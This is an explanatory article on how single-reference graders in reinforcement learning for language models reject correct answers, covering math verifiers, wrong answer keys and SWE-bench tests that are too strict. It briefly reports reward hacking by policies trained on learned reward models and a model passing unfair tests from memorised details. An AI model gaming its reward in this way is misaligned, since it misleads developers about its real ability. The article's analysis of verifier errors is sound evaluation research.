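# When Graders Reject Correct Answers: Single-Reference Grading in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

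## How does a reference answer become a reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model writes a response, an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The check usually relies on a single reference for each task, which may be a stored answer, a worked solution, or a set of tests. A response earns a reward if it agrees with the reference and nothing otherwise. Because the check uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, it rejects some correct responses.

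The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly released language models. At the time, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns from human preferences how to score a response. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school word problems, competition mathematics problems, and instructions with checkable constraints. For the word problems, the function compared the last number in the response with the reference answer.

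Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### One problem through the training loop

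A training set might pair the question "How likely is the sum of two fair dice to be even?" with the reference answer 1/2.

At the start of a training step, the training program gives the question to the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The program then samples several responses, called rollouts, which differ because the sampling is random. Eight rollouts are enough for the dice example. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 responses.

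Each rollout contains reasoning and then a final answer, which the model is prompted to put in a marked place, often a box. A verifier, meaning any program or model that turns a response into a reward, extracts this answer and compares it with the reference. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes this comparison as a function of the question, the response and the reference answer. The function returns 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference, given the question, and 0 otherwise.

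The reasoning does not affect this comparison. One rollout may count 18 even sums among the 36 equally likely pairs of faces. Another may use the fact that, whatever the first die shows, exactly half the faces of the second die make the sum even. Both rollouts earn a reward of 1 because they end in 1/2.

Suppose two of the eight rollouts answer 1/2. Four treat the eleven possible sums as equally likely, count six even ones and answer 6/11. The last two count only the case where both dice are even and answer 1/4. If the verifier makes no mistakes, it gives the first two rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

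Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns those rewards into an update. It first computes an advantage for each rollout:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the dice question, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

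| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6/11 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO then assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout, so the grade on a short boxed answer determines whether training reinforces or discourages pages of reasoning. Here, the update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six. To keep the change small, the algorithm clips large shifts in probability and penalizes the policy for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

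The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) intuitively describes the GRPO update as comparing several answers to one question. The Tülu 3 team used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the answers as the estimate, so it doesn't need that network.

A rollout's advantage therefore depends on the other rollouts in its group. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one has −√(p/(1 − p)), so a rare success on a hard question gets a large positive advantage. Later in training, when six of the eight rollouts answer 1/2, each correct rollout gets only +0.58 and each incorrect one gets −1.73. When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero because every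 reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question in that step.

Later versions of the algorithm change the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. Under that variant, the advantages in the table would be +0.75 and −0.25. The signs would stay the same, and so would the direction of the update.

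### Rules, tests and model graders

A rule-based verifier, one of three main kinds, extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four such programs. One looks first for an exact string match, then for numbers that differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, and finally for algebraic equality, using the software library SymPy. An answer of 0.5 does not exactly match a reference of 1/2, so it can pass only at a later stage. Each stage is a design decision, and programs that developers treat as interchangeable make these decisions differently.

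For code, the verifier runs the program that the model wrote. DeepSeek ran each solution to a programming problem against predefined test cases. The tests replace the reference answer, and because they check what a program does, two programs with no line in common can both pass. The tests still depend on what someone expected a correct program to do, and that person often had one particular solution at hand.

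Model graders are language models that judge a response. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types by their inputs. A reference-free reward model receives the question and the response, while a reference-based one also receives the reference answer and judges whether the response matches it. A model grader can use context that rules handle badly. Rule-based verifiers struggle with pairs such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), but a model grader may recognise that they are the same duration.

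A single training run can combine all of these. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs code in an isolated environment and uses exact matching when the answer has one definite form. When an answer can be correctly expressed in several ways, the system uses models trained to predict whether a response means the same as the reference.

Although model graders are more flexible, developers built reasoning models on rules partly because a string comparison takes almost no computing power and nobody has to label the responses. They also wanted to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that raise its reward without doing the task better. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the models would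 have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety in the final R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, after finding that longer use could lead to hacking. When the Tülu 3 team added a reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards, the results became noisier, and performance on school word problems was better with the verifiable rewards alone.

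The preference for rules applied only to tasks that rules can score. For hard-to-verify tasks, developers have since turned to model graders and to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's later model, V4, combines rubric-guided training data with a model that generates its judgements as text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training one model both to solve tasks and to judge solutions, so that it can also use its reasoning ability to grade.

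### Two kinds of error

A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a correct response and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. The following invented example shows a verifier's verdicts on 100 responses, 60 of which are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 51 | 9 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Incorrect responses | 1 (false positive) | 39 | 40 |
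| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, here 51 of 60, or 85%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 51 of 52, or 98%. Rule-based verifiers in mathematics tend to have very high precision and lower recall. DeepSeek's concern about hacking was about false positives, which are rare when precision is high.

The table also gives a third figure, the share of rejected responses that are correct, which is easy to confuse with the false negative rate. Of the 48 rejected responses, 9 were correct, or 19%. The false negative rate is 15%, because the verifier rejected 9 of the 60 correct responses. Xu and colleagues report their best-known result as a share of rejected responses, whereas Huang and colleagues report recall, so readers need to convert the numbers before comparing them. The gap between the two measures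 widens when the policy is strong. If 95 of 100 responses are correct and the verifier rejects 5 of those along with all 5 incorrect ones, the false negative rate is about 5%, but half of the rejected responses are correct.

All these figures depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that a developer who wants valid reasoning must treat a right answer reached through faulty steps as a false positive, while a developer who cares only about the final answer would accept it. The definition also affects false negatives. Huang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, label each response by whether it agreed with the target answer. This method finds correct answers that the rules failed to match, but it does not detect mistakes in the target answer.

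### Three causes of wrongful rejection

The most familiar reason a grader rejects a correct answer is a difference of form, as when the reference is 1/2 and the response is 0.5. Xu and colleagues sorted such cases into seven broad classes with 31 subtypes. In one of their examples, the reference gives an interval, (−∞, −5), and the response gives the inequality k < −5. In another, the same pairs of numbers appear in a different order. Xin found that even adding a full stop after the expression can make a grader reject an answer it would otherwise accept. A full stop cannot change the value of an expression, so such a rejection is provably a false negative, and no human or model has to review it.

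Other cases are less clear, such as the examples in *TinyV* where the reference is 1.27% and the response is 1.3%, or the reference is 600/7 and the response is 85.71. Many examiners would accept a rounded answer to a practical question but not to one that asks for an exact value. Any count of false negatives therefore includes some judgement about how much rounding to allow.

A response can also differ from the reference in substance and still be right, because some tasks have more than one solution. If the task is to find two prime numbers that add up to 24, a model may answer 5 and 19 when the reference is 11 and 13. Better handling of notation would not help, since the two answers are different. The verifier would have to check the conditions in the question, that both numbers are prime and that they add up to 24.

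The same difficulty appears when models operate software. *UI-Mate* (2026) automatically builds training tasks for agents that use graphical interfaces. Every verifier must return 0 for the untouched starting state and 1 for a completed reference state. A verifier that accepts only that reference state meets both requirements but rejects every other way of completing the task. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a refinement stage, which checks whether the verifier captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

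Finally, the reference itself may be wrong or incomplete. If a data set stores only 3 as the solution of x² = 9, the verifier rejects the correct response "3 and −3" and accepts the incomplete answer 3. Even a perfect equivalence checker would make both errors, because it compares responses only with the reference. Xu and colleagues came across three questions with incorrect reference answers while checking for differences of form. Even carefully annotated data can contain many errors. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a data set in which trained annotators marked individual steps of mathematical solutions.

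## How often are correct mathematical answers marked wrong?

The most widely cited figure is 38.5%, from an audit by Xu and colleagues. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. They graded the answers against the dataset's reference answers using Prime Verifier, a common rule-based verifier that recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions instead of only matching strings. The verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer, spread across 95,000 problems.

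Two larger language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then regraded each rejected response using the question and the reference answer. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. About 87,000 responses, or 38.5% of the rejections, met that condition. They came from 40,000 problems, or 42.1% of the problems with at least one rejection. On average, the verifier wrongly rejected about two of the four answers to each affected problem. This clustering makes sense if the errors often result from how the reference was written. The error rate also varied by problem source. In CN_K12, a set of Chinese school exercises, more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

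The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 responses by hand and found one error, an answer with a missing component. Given the sample size, the true share of errors could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would barely change the total. However, they sampled only responses that both models had approved, so the check doesn't show how many of the other 139,000 rejected responses were correct. Requiring both models to approve a response probably made the count too low, because a correct response went uncounted if either model missed it.

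Two language models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent examiners. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading model judges were together worth only about two independent votes. The manual check offers some protection against shared mistakes, at least where both models wrongly approved an answer, but none against wrong reference answers, because both models compared the response with the reference.

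### Why 38.5% is not the false negative rate

In the body of their paper, Xu and colleagues report that over 38% of the responses the verifier rejected were correct. In their abstract, they wrongly describe this figure as a share of all responses, writing that "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives". With four answers to each of 250,000 problems, there were a million responses, so 38% would be 380,000, but the verifier rejected only 226,000.

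The published totals also allow a rough estimate of the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier rejected. If the verifier rejected 226,000 of a million responses, it accepted at most 774,000. If all of those were correct, adding the 87,000 wrongly rejected responses gives 861,000 correct responses and a false negative rate of about 10%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some of the 774,000 responses had no boxed answer and so never reached the comparison. If there were 100,000 of these, the rate would be about 11%.

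Other measurements fall in the same range. Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Huang and colleagues measured an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics, which implies a false negative rate of 7% to 14%. On this evidence, a rule-based verifier wrongly rejects roughly one in ten correct answers in mathematics.

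The confusion has spread to later work. Xin credits "false-negative rates near 38%" to a paper by Cai and colleagues, but Gupta and Joshi take their figure of 10.4% from the same paper. The difference matters because Cai and colleagues proposed a correction to the training update that takes the false negative rate as its input. A developer who entered 38% when the true rate was 10% would overcorrect.

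The share of rejected answers that are actually correct can also make a verifier look better than it is on hard problems, because many of the other rejected answers really are wrong. Suppose a policy attempts a set of hard problems and gives 2,500 correct answers and 4,200 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 700 of the correct answers and rejects everything else. Of its 6,000 rejections, 1,800 (30%) were correct answers. That is a smaller share than in the Big-Math audit, yet the verifier's recall is low, and the policy is rewarded for only 28% of its correct answers.

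Developers sometimes correct wrongful rejections in evaluation but not in training. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a physics benchmark with a rule-based checker. For published scores, they have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. For training rewards, they use only the rules, to avoid reward hacking, so a correct answer that only the language model would recognise receives no reward.

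### What the rejected answers looked like

To find out why Prime Verifier rejected correct answers, Xu and colleagues had Grok-3-mini assign each affected problem to one of the seven classes in their taxonomy. Language differences were the most common, followed by formatting and then notation. The table gives one of their examples for each class.

| Class | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
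| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | 2:1 | 2/1 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of numbers | 10³ | 1000 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Symbols | α, β | a, b |

Some differences in wording are easy for a grading program to handle, and others are hard. In one case the reference was "1,3" and the response was "1 and 3", which a single extra rule could handle. But "odd" is a complete answer only if the question asks how many participants there can be, and a program that compares two strings without the question cannot check that. Because people can phrase an answer in endless ways, adding rules one at a time will never cover all these differences.

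Formatting differences are usually simpler. The reference might be "N=n" and the response "n", or the two might differ only in spacing. Notation differences arise when there are two accepted ways to write the same thing. A vector can be written as a column or as a row of coordinates in brackets, and a pair of roots can be written as 1 ± √19 or listed separately. Some conventions conflict, since many countries write 3.14 as 3,14, which an English-language parser may read as a list of two numbers.

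The classes also include answers that a strict examiner could reject. An angle of 18.8 without a degree sign is fine if the question asks for degrees, but otherwise it could mean radians. The letters a and b can replace α and β only if the question leaves the names open. When the reference is x₁, x₂ and the response is x¹, x², a reader could take the response for powers of x. Because a language model sorted the cases and several classes overlap, the ranking of causes is less certain than the total.

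### An audit that needs no judge

In an audit published in September 2026, Xin rewrote the reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. This avoided the need to collect answers from a model and decide which were correct. The technique, called metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering.

In one test, Xin uses a rule to rewrite a reference answer, such as \frac{1}{2} (LaTeX for one half), as an equivalent string. The rule may add a full stop or a line break, or replace \frac with \dfrac, which prints the same fraction larger. The verifier receives the rewritten string as the response and the original as the reference, so every rejection is a false negative. Other rules change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, so every acceptance is a false positive.

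Xin wrote 43 rules and applied them to 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from three data sets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and Big-Math. Xin made up the other 2,000 because sets and intervals, which cause many parsing problems, appeared in only 0.1% of the real answers. Four verifiers graded the results, producing 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, a library from the company Hugging Face. The default configuration looks for LaTeX, and the other was restricted to plain expressions. The third verifier was a program from the DeepSeekMath project that standardises strings before comparing them. The fourth tried exact, numerical and algebraic comparison in turn.

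| Verifier | Accepted, among rewrites it claims to handle | Same, real reference answers only | No verdict | Accepted, among all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath string comparison | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0% | about 87% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | 0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | 0% | about 42% |

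Xin's headline result is the range in the first column of percentages, 53.8% to 95.2%. The inputs differed slightly between verifiers, although Xin describes them as identical. To be fair to programs with a narrow purpose, Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle. The string comparison program doesn't claim to handle sets or unreduced fractions, so its failures on them did not count. The last column includes such cases, using the rejection rates in Xin's appendix, and the range becomes about 42% to 87%. The string comparison program also loses its lead when the invented reference answers are left out. The plain-expression configuration scores low however the results are counted.

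That configuration differs from the default Math-Verify only in which kind of expression it extracts, yet the two disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A model's benchmark score or training reward can therefore depend heavily on a setting that, according to Xin, researchers almost never report.

### Rejections and missing verdicts

The cascade made a different kind of error from the other three programs. Every verdict it returned on an equivalent rewrite was correct, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites because it failed to parse the expression. More than half of those failures involved unreduced fractions, such as 2/4 for 1/2.

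Xin calls the share of inputs that receive a verdict the verifier's coverage, and reports it separately because wrong verdicts and crashes need different repairs. A program that rejects 2/4 has a faulty comparison, while one that crashes on it has a faulty parser. Without this distinction, a broken verifier can also look reliable, since one that crashed on every incorrect answer would have a false positive rate of zero without having recognised any of them. The distinction may not affect the policy, because a training program that gives no reward when the verifier crashes treats a crash exactly like a rejection.

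### How much of the problem is punctuation?

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in the default Math-Verify configuration and 74.1% in the plain-expression configuration. Xin concludes that the main weakness of these programs is careless string cleaning, whereas Hugging Face had suggested it was the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Careless cleaning would be easier to fix, since a programmer can remove a trailing full stop with one line of code.

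The 93.0% figure partly reflects the choice of tests, however. Whitespace and punctuation changes made up 15,704 of the 31,266 equivalent rewrites, about half. The library's default configuration rejected 37.2% of these, even though the only change was a harmless space, line break or punctuation mark. It rejected rewritten sets at nearly the same rate, 37.5%, but there were only 634 of them, so they contributed just 3.8% of the failures. With equal numbers of each, the two categories would have accounted for about the same share.

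How often a model loses reward this way depends on how often it writes answers in these forms. Xin acknowledges that the rewrites don't appear at equal rates in real responses, so an acceptance rate of 53.8% doesn't mean that a verifier will reject 46% of a model's correct answers. A policy that never puts a full stop inside the box, for example, is unaffected by a verifier's failure to handle one. For the same reason, the results don't establish a lower bound on the false negative rate for real responses, contrary to Xin's description. The rewrites can show for certain which correct answers a verifier rejects, but estimating how often this happens in practice requires real responses like those in the Big-Math audit, which covers only one model and one verifier.

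### How 10,001 passes for 10,000

Making a verifier more lenient reduces false negatives, but it can create false positives. The cascade in Xin's audit accepts a number if its relative difference from the reference is at most one part in ten thousand:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

This tolerance is useful for rounded decimals. A response of 85.71 passes when the reference is 600/7, because the relative difference is about 0.00005.

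Suppose a question asks for the number of ways to arrange some objects, and the reference is 10,000. A response of 10,001 is wrong, but the cascade accepts it because the relative difference is exactly 0.0001. With a reference of 5,000, a response of 5,001 would fail because the relative difference is 0.0002. With a reference of 1,000,000, every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100 would pass.

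Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate was 16.0%, but that average is of little use to a developer because the errors depended entirely on the size of the reference. The other three verifiers rejected all 1,287 answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

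Xin's method assumes that every reference answer is correct, and the annotators in the Big-Math audit mostly assumed the same. Wrong answer keys therefore cause errors beyond those the two audits counted, and the number of these extra errors varies widely between data sets.

The rate is low for simple, heavily used problems. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 problems chosen at random from the GSM8K test set. The researchers examined the problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions, about 2% in total. The true number may be higher, because this method misses any wrong answer in the key that o3 agreed with.

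*ASyMOB* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for symbolic mathematics, cites labelling and formatting error rates of up to 5–10% in existing mathematical benchmarks. One example, from the competition problems in OlympiadBench, is to find y as a function of x given log₂ x − 2 log₂ y = 2. The left side equals log₂(x/y²), so x/y² = 4 and y = ½√x. The data set's worked solution reaches this result, but its stored final answer has a stray comma: "½, √x". A program parses that as a list of two items and rejects the correct answer.

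Reviews of harder collections have led to many more changes. In *Omni-MATH-2*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) edited 647 problems (14.6%) in an olympiad-level benchmark. They marked another 247 as unsuitable for ordinary answer checking, for example because they asked for a proof, depended on an image or had no reference answer. The edits include formatting repairs, so the share of problems with wrong reference answers is smaller than 14.6%.

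Expert authorship does not prevent such errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. These totals do not separate wrong answers from flawed questions, but either can cause a grader to reject sound mathematics.

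Benchmarks receive more scrutiny than most training data. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on how to distribute rewards across a chain of reasoning, reports a manual check of a training set derived from open-rs, a collection of about 7,000 problems. It gives the error rate as 15, evidently meaning 15%. The answer in the dataset was wrong for almost every question that looked easy but was labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution.

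This pattern is likely to recur wherever developers judge difficulty by how often a model's answers match the key, because a wrong key makes an easy question look hard. Choosing hard questions for training then increases the share with wrong keys. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and that a model reliably solves 80% of the rest. If a developer keeps only the questions the model seems to fail, 196 sound questions and up to 20 with wrong keys will remain, so the error rate could rise from 2% to about 9%.

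Automatic screening has trouble telling questions with wrong keys from questions that are just hard. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics whose training data included wrong keys. To find them, a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved every question again, and a second model judged whether the new answer matched the key. One attempt confirmed about 80% of the data set, and four more attempts at each remaining question confirmed another 8%. The other 12% may have had wrong keys or been too difficult for the model. Discarding them all would remove many errors, but also some of the questions a policy could learn the most from.

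## How often do tests reject working code?

Tests for code avoid most of the formatting errors that affect the grading of mathematics, but they can still reject a correct program if they check a detail the task didn't specify.

Tests can reject working code in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task combines an issue (a description of a bug or missing feature) with the pull request (a contributor's submitted changes) that resolved it. A coding agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own changes, called a patch. The verifier applies the patch and runs tests that the agent cannot see. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass. The others, called regression tests, passed before and must still pass.

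The tests that must start passing come from the pull request. Their author usually wrote them to confirm that a finished fix worked, not to define what every acceptable fix must do. Before adding a task, dataset builders check only that that fix, the reference patch, passes the tests and that the old code fails them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this check proves that a patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will. The tests therefore act as a single reference. The risk of rejecting correct code is smaller in programming competitions, where the problem statement defines the correct outputs and organisers can write a checker for problems that have more than one.

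### Narrow and wide tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two ways tests can be too strict. Narrow tests enforce an implementation choice that the task description leaves open, such as a function's name. Wide tests check behaviour the description does not mention.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. The issue asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to include type hints in its diagrams. The contributor who fixed it put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. If an agent's patch draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name, the test file fails with an import error before any of its tests can run.

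The tests for sympy-18199 check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. The description reports one bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, zero is a solution, but the function failed to return it. The pull request also resolved two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

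In the task django-16667, a web form element with separate menus for the year, month and day crashes with an `OverflowError` when a request contains a very large number. The goal is to stop the crash, but the issue doesn't specify what the element should return instead. For other invalid dates, the existing code catches the error and returns the submitted values as text, so an obvious fix is to make it catch this error too. The reference patch returns "0-0-0", and the test accepts only that string. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) examined 15 coding agents' patches for this task in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. Thirteen extended the existing error handling, and none of the 15 passed.

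Reasonable people can disagree about what a task includes. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, MONAI-2454, the issue describes a function that mishandles zero-dimensional arrays, but the test also passes it the plain integer 5. One of two model judges classified the integer as outside the task. The other pointed out that the issue explains the underlying cause with an integer example, so a fix that handled only arrays would be incomplete.

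### What the expert audits found

OpenAI had already tried to remove tasks with unfair tests. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, progress on this benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

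OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. At least 59.4% of these 138 tasks had serious flaws. Narrow tests affected 35.5%, wide tests affected 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Tests that reject correct patches make such failures more likely. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, so if the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI summarizes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown lists 75 with narrow or wide tests and puts the other seven in the miscellaneous group.

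Models can sometimes pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A task's pass rate is therefore weak evidence that its tests are fair, at least when the reference patch is public.

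OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Five months later, it published an audit of that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers to each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the share of broken tasks as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

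"Broken" tasks here include those with misleading descriptions or tests that are too weak, as well as those whose tests reject correct code. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. On the other hand, neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit may have missed some flaws.

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a revised set of 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Agents solve up to 99.4% of them, whereas the best score on the old set was 80.3% at the time of OpenAI's audit. Agents improved in the meantime, so the revision does not explain the whole difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Arctic-SWE* by running the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on both sets before training it. It solved 31.9% of the old set and 48.8% of the new one, though some of that increase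 may come from the removal of difficult tasks.

### Can a language model find the unfair tests?

Having six engineers review each task is too expensive for most developers. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tested whether language models could do the reviews instead. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only the task description and the tests. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who had not seen the tests or the original patch, and to decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass.

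Each model scored each task from 1 to 4. A 1 means the tests check what the description states, and a 2 means they add only what a careful reader would infer. A 3 means they accept only one of several valid choices, such as one exact wording of an error message. A 4 means they depend on how the author wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as overspecified if both models scored it 3 or higher.

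Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or fair. The overspecified tasks came from earlier human reviews of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro. The fair tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All three reviewers had approved each of these, and at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved it, with patches that differed from one another. After developing the judges' instructions on separate tasks, Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on 206 new ones. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%).

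These examples were relatively clear, so accuracy on borderline tasks could be lower. On the 206 tasks, Claude alone had the same two error rates as the two judges together. GPT found slightly more of the overspecified tasks but flagged 18% of the fair ones. The four apparent mistakes were debatable, because in each case both judges found a real choice that the description left open, such as the order of a list. Most agents happened to make the choice that the tests required.

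Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The figure for Pro is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no known fair tasks from that benchmark. All the judging, including the validation, cost about $94.

On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Difficulty explains only part of the gap, because even among tasks that human reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, the agents solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. But a low success rate does not prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment.

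### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tasks' tests to remove only requirements that the description did not specify. The rewritten tests had to reject the old code and accept both the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. They then used these tests to regrade patches from the top 30 agents that had failed the original new-behaviour tests without breaking a regression test. There were 2,186 such patches, across 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

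Of these patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. In django-11790, for example, the issue is that a login form's HTML no longer includes a maximum length. The original test requires the program to store the length as the integer 255. Many agents stored the text "255", which produces the same HTML, and 22 of the 23 failed patches passed once the test checked the HTML instead. In pylint-4661, the test requires the program to keep its data in a different folder from the one specified in the issue. None of the top 30 agents passed the original test, but all 30 of their patches passed the loosened one.

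Looser tests accept more patches even when the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control. They took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, with 417 failed patches, and made Claude loosen one requirement in each task's tests. 29% of the patches then passed. In another version, Claude could leave the tests unchanged and did not see the judges' comments.

| Tasks | Instructions to Claude | Tasks with valid loosened tests | Failed patches that then passed |
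|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen, with the judges' comments | 93 | 61% of 2,186 |
| 108 flagged | Loosen if necessary, without comments | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% of 417 |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen if necessary, without comments | 0 | 0% of 417 |

The difference between 61% and 29% supports the judges, but there were only 79 control tasks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 14 to 50 percentage points. Five of those tasks produced 96 of the 120 passing patches. Aggarwal and Hu read some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the original tests had correctly rejected them because they fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

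The same thing could have happened on flagged tasks, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of these patches that deserved to pass. The loosened test for pylint-4661 would also accept the folder `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. Claude was also one of the judges, so its refusal to change any unflagged test partly repeats its earlier verdict.

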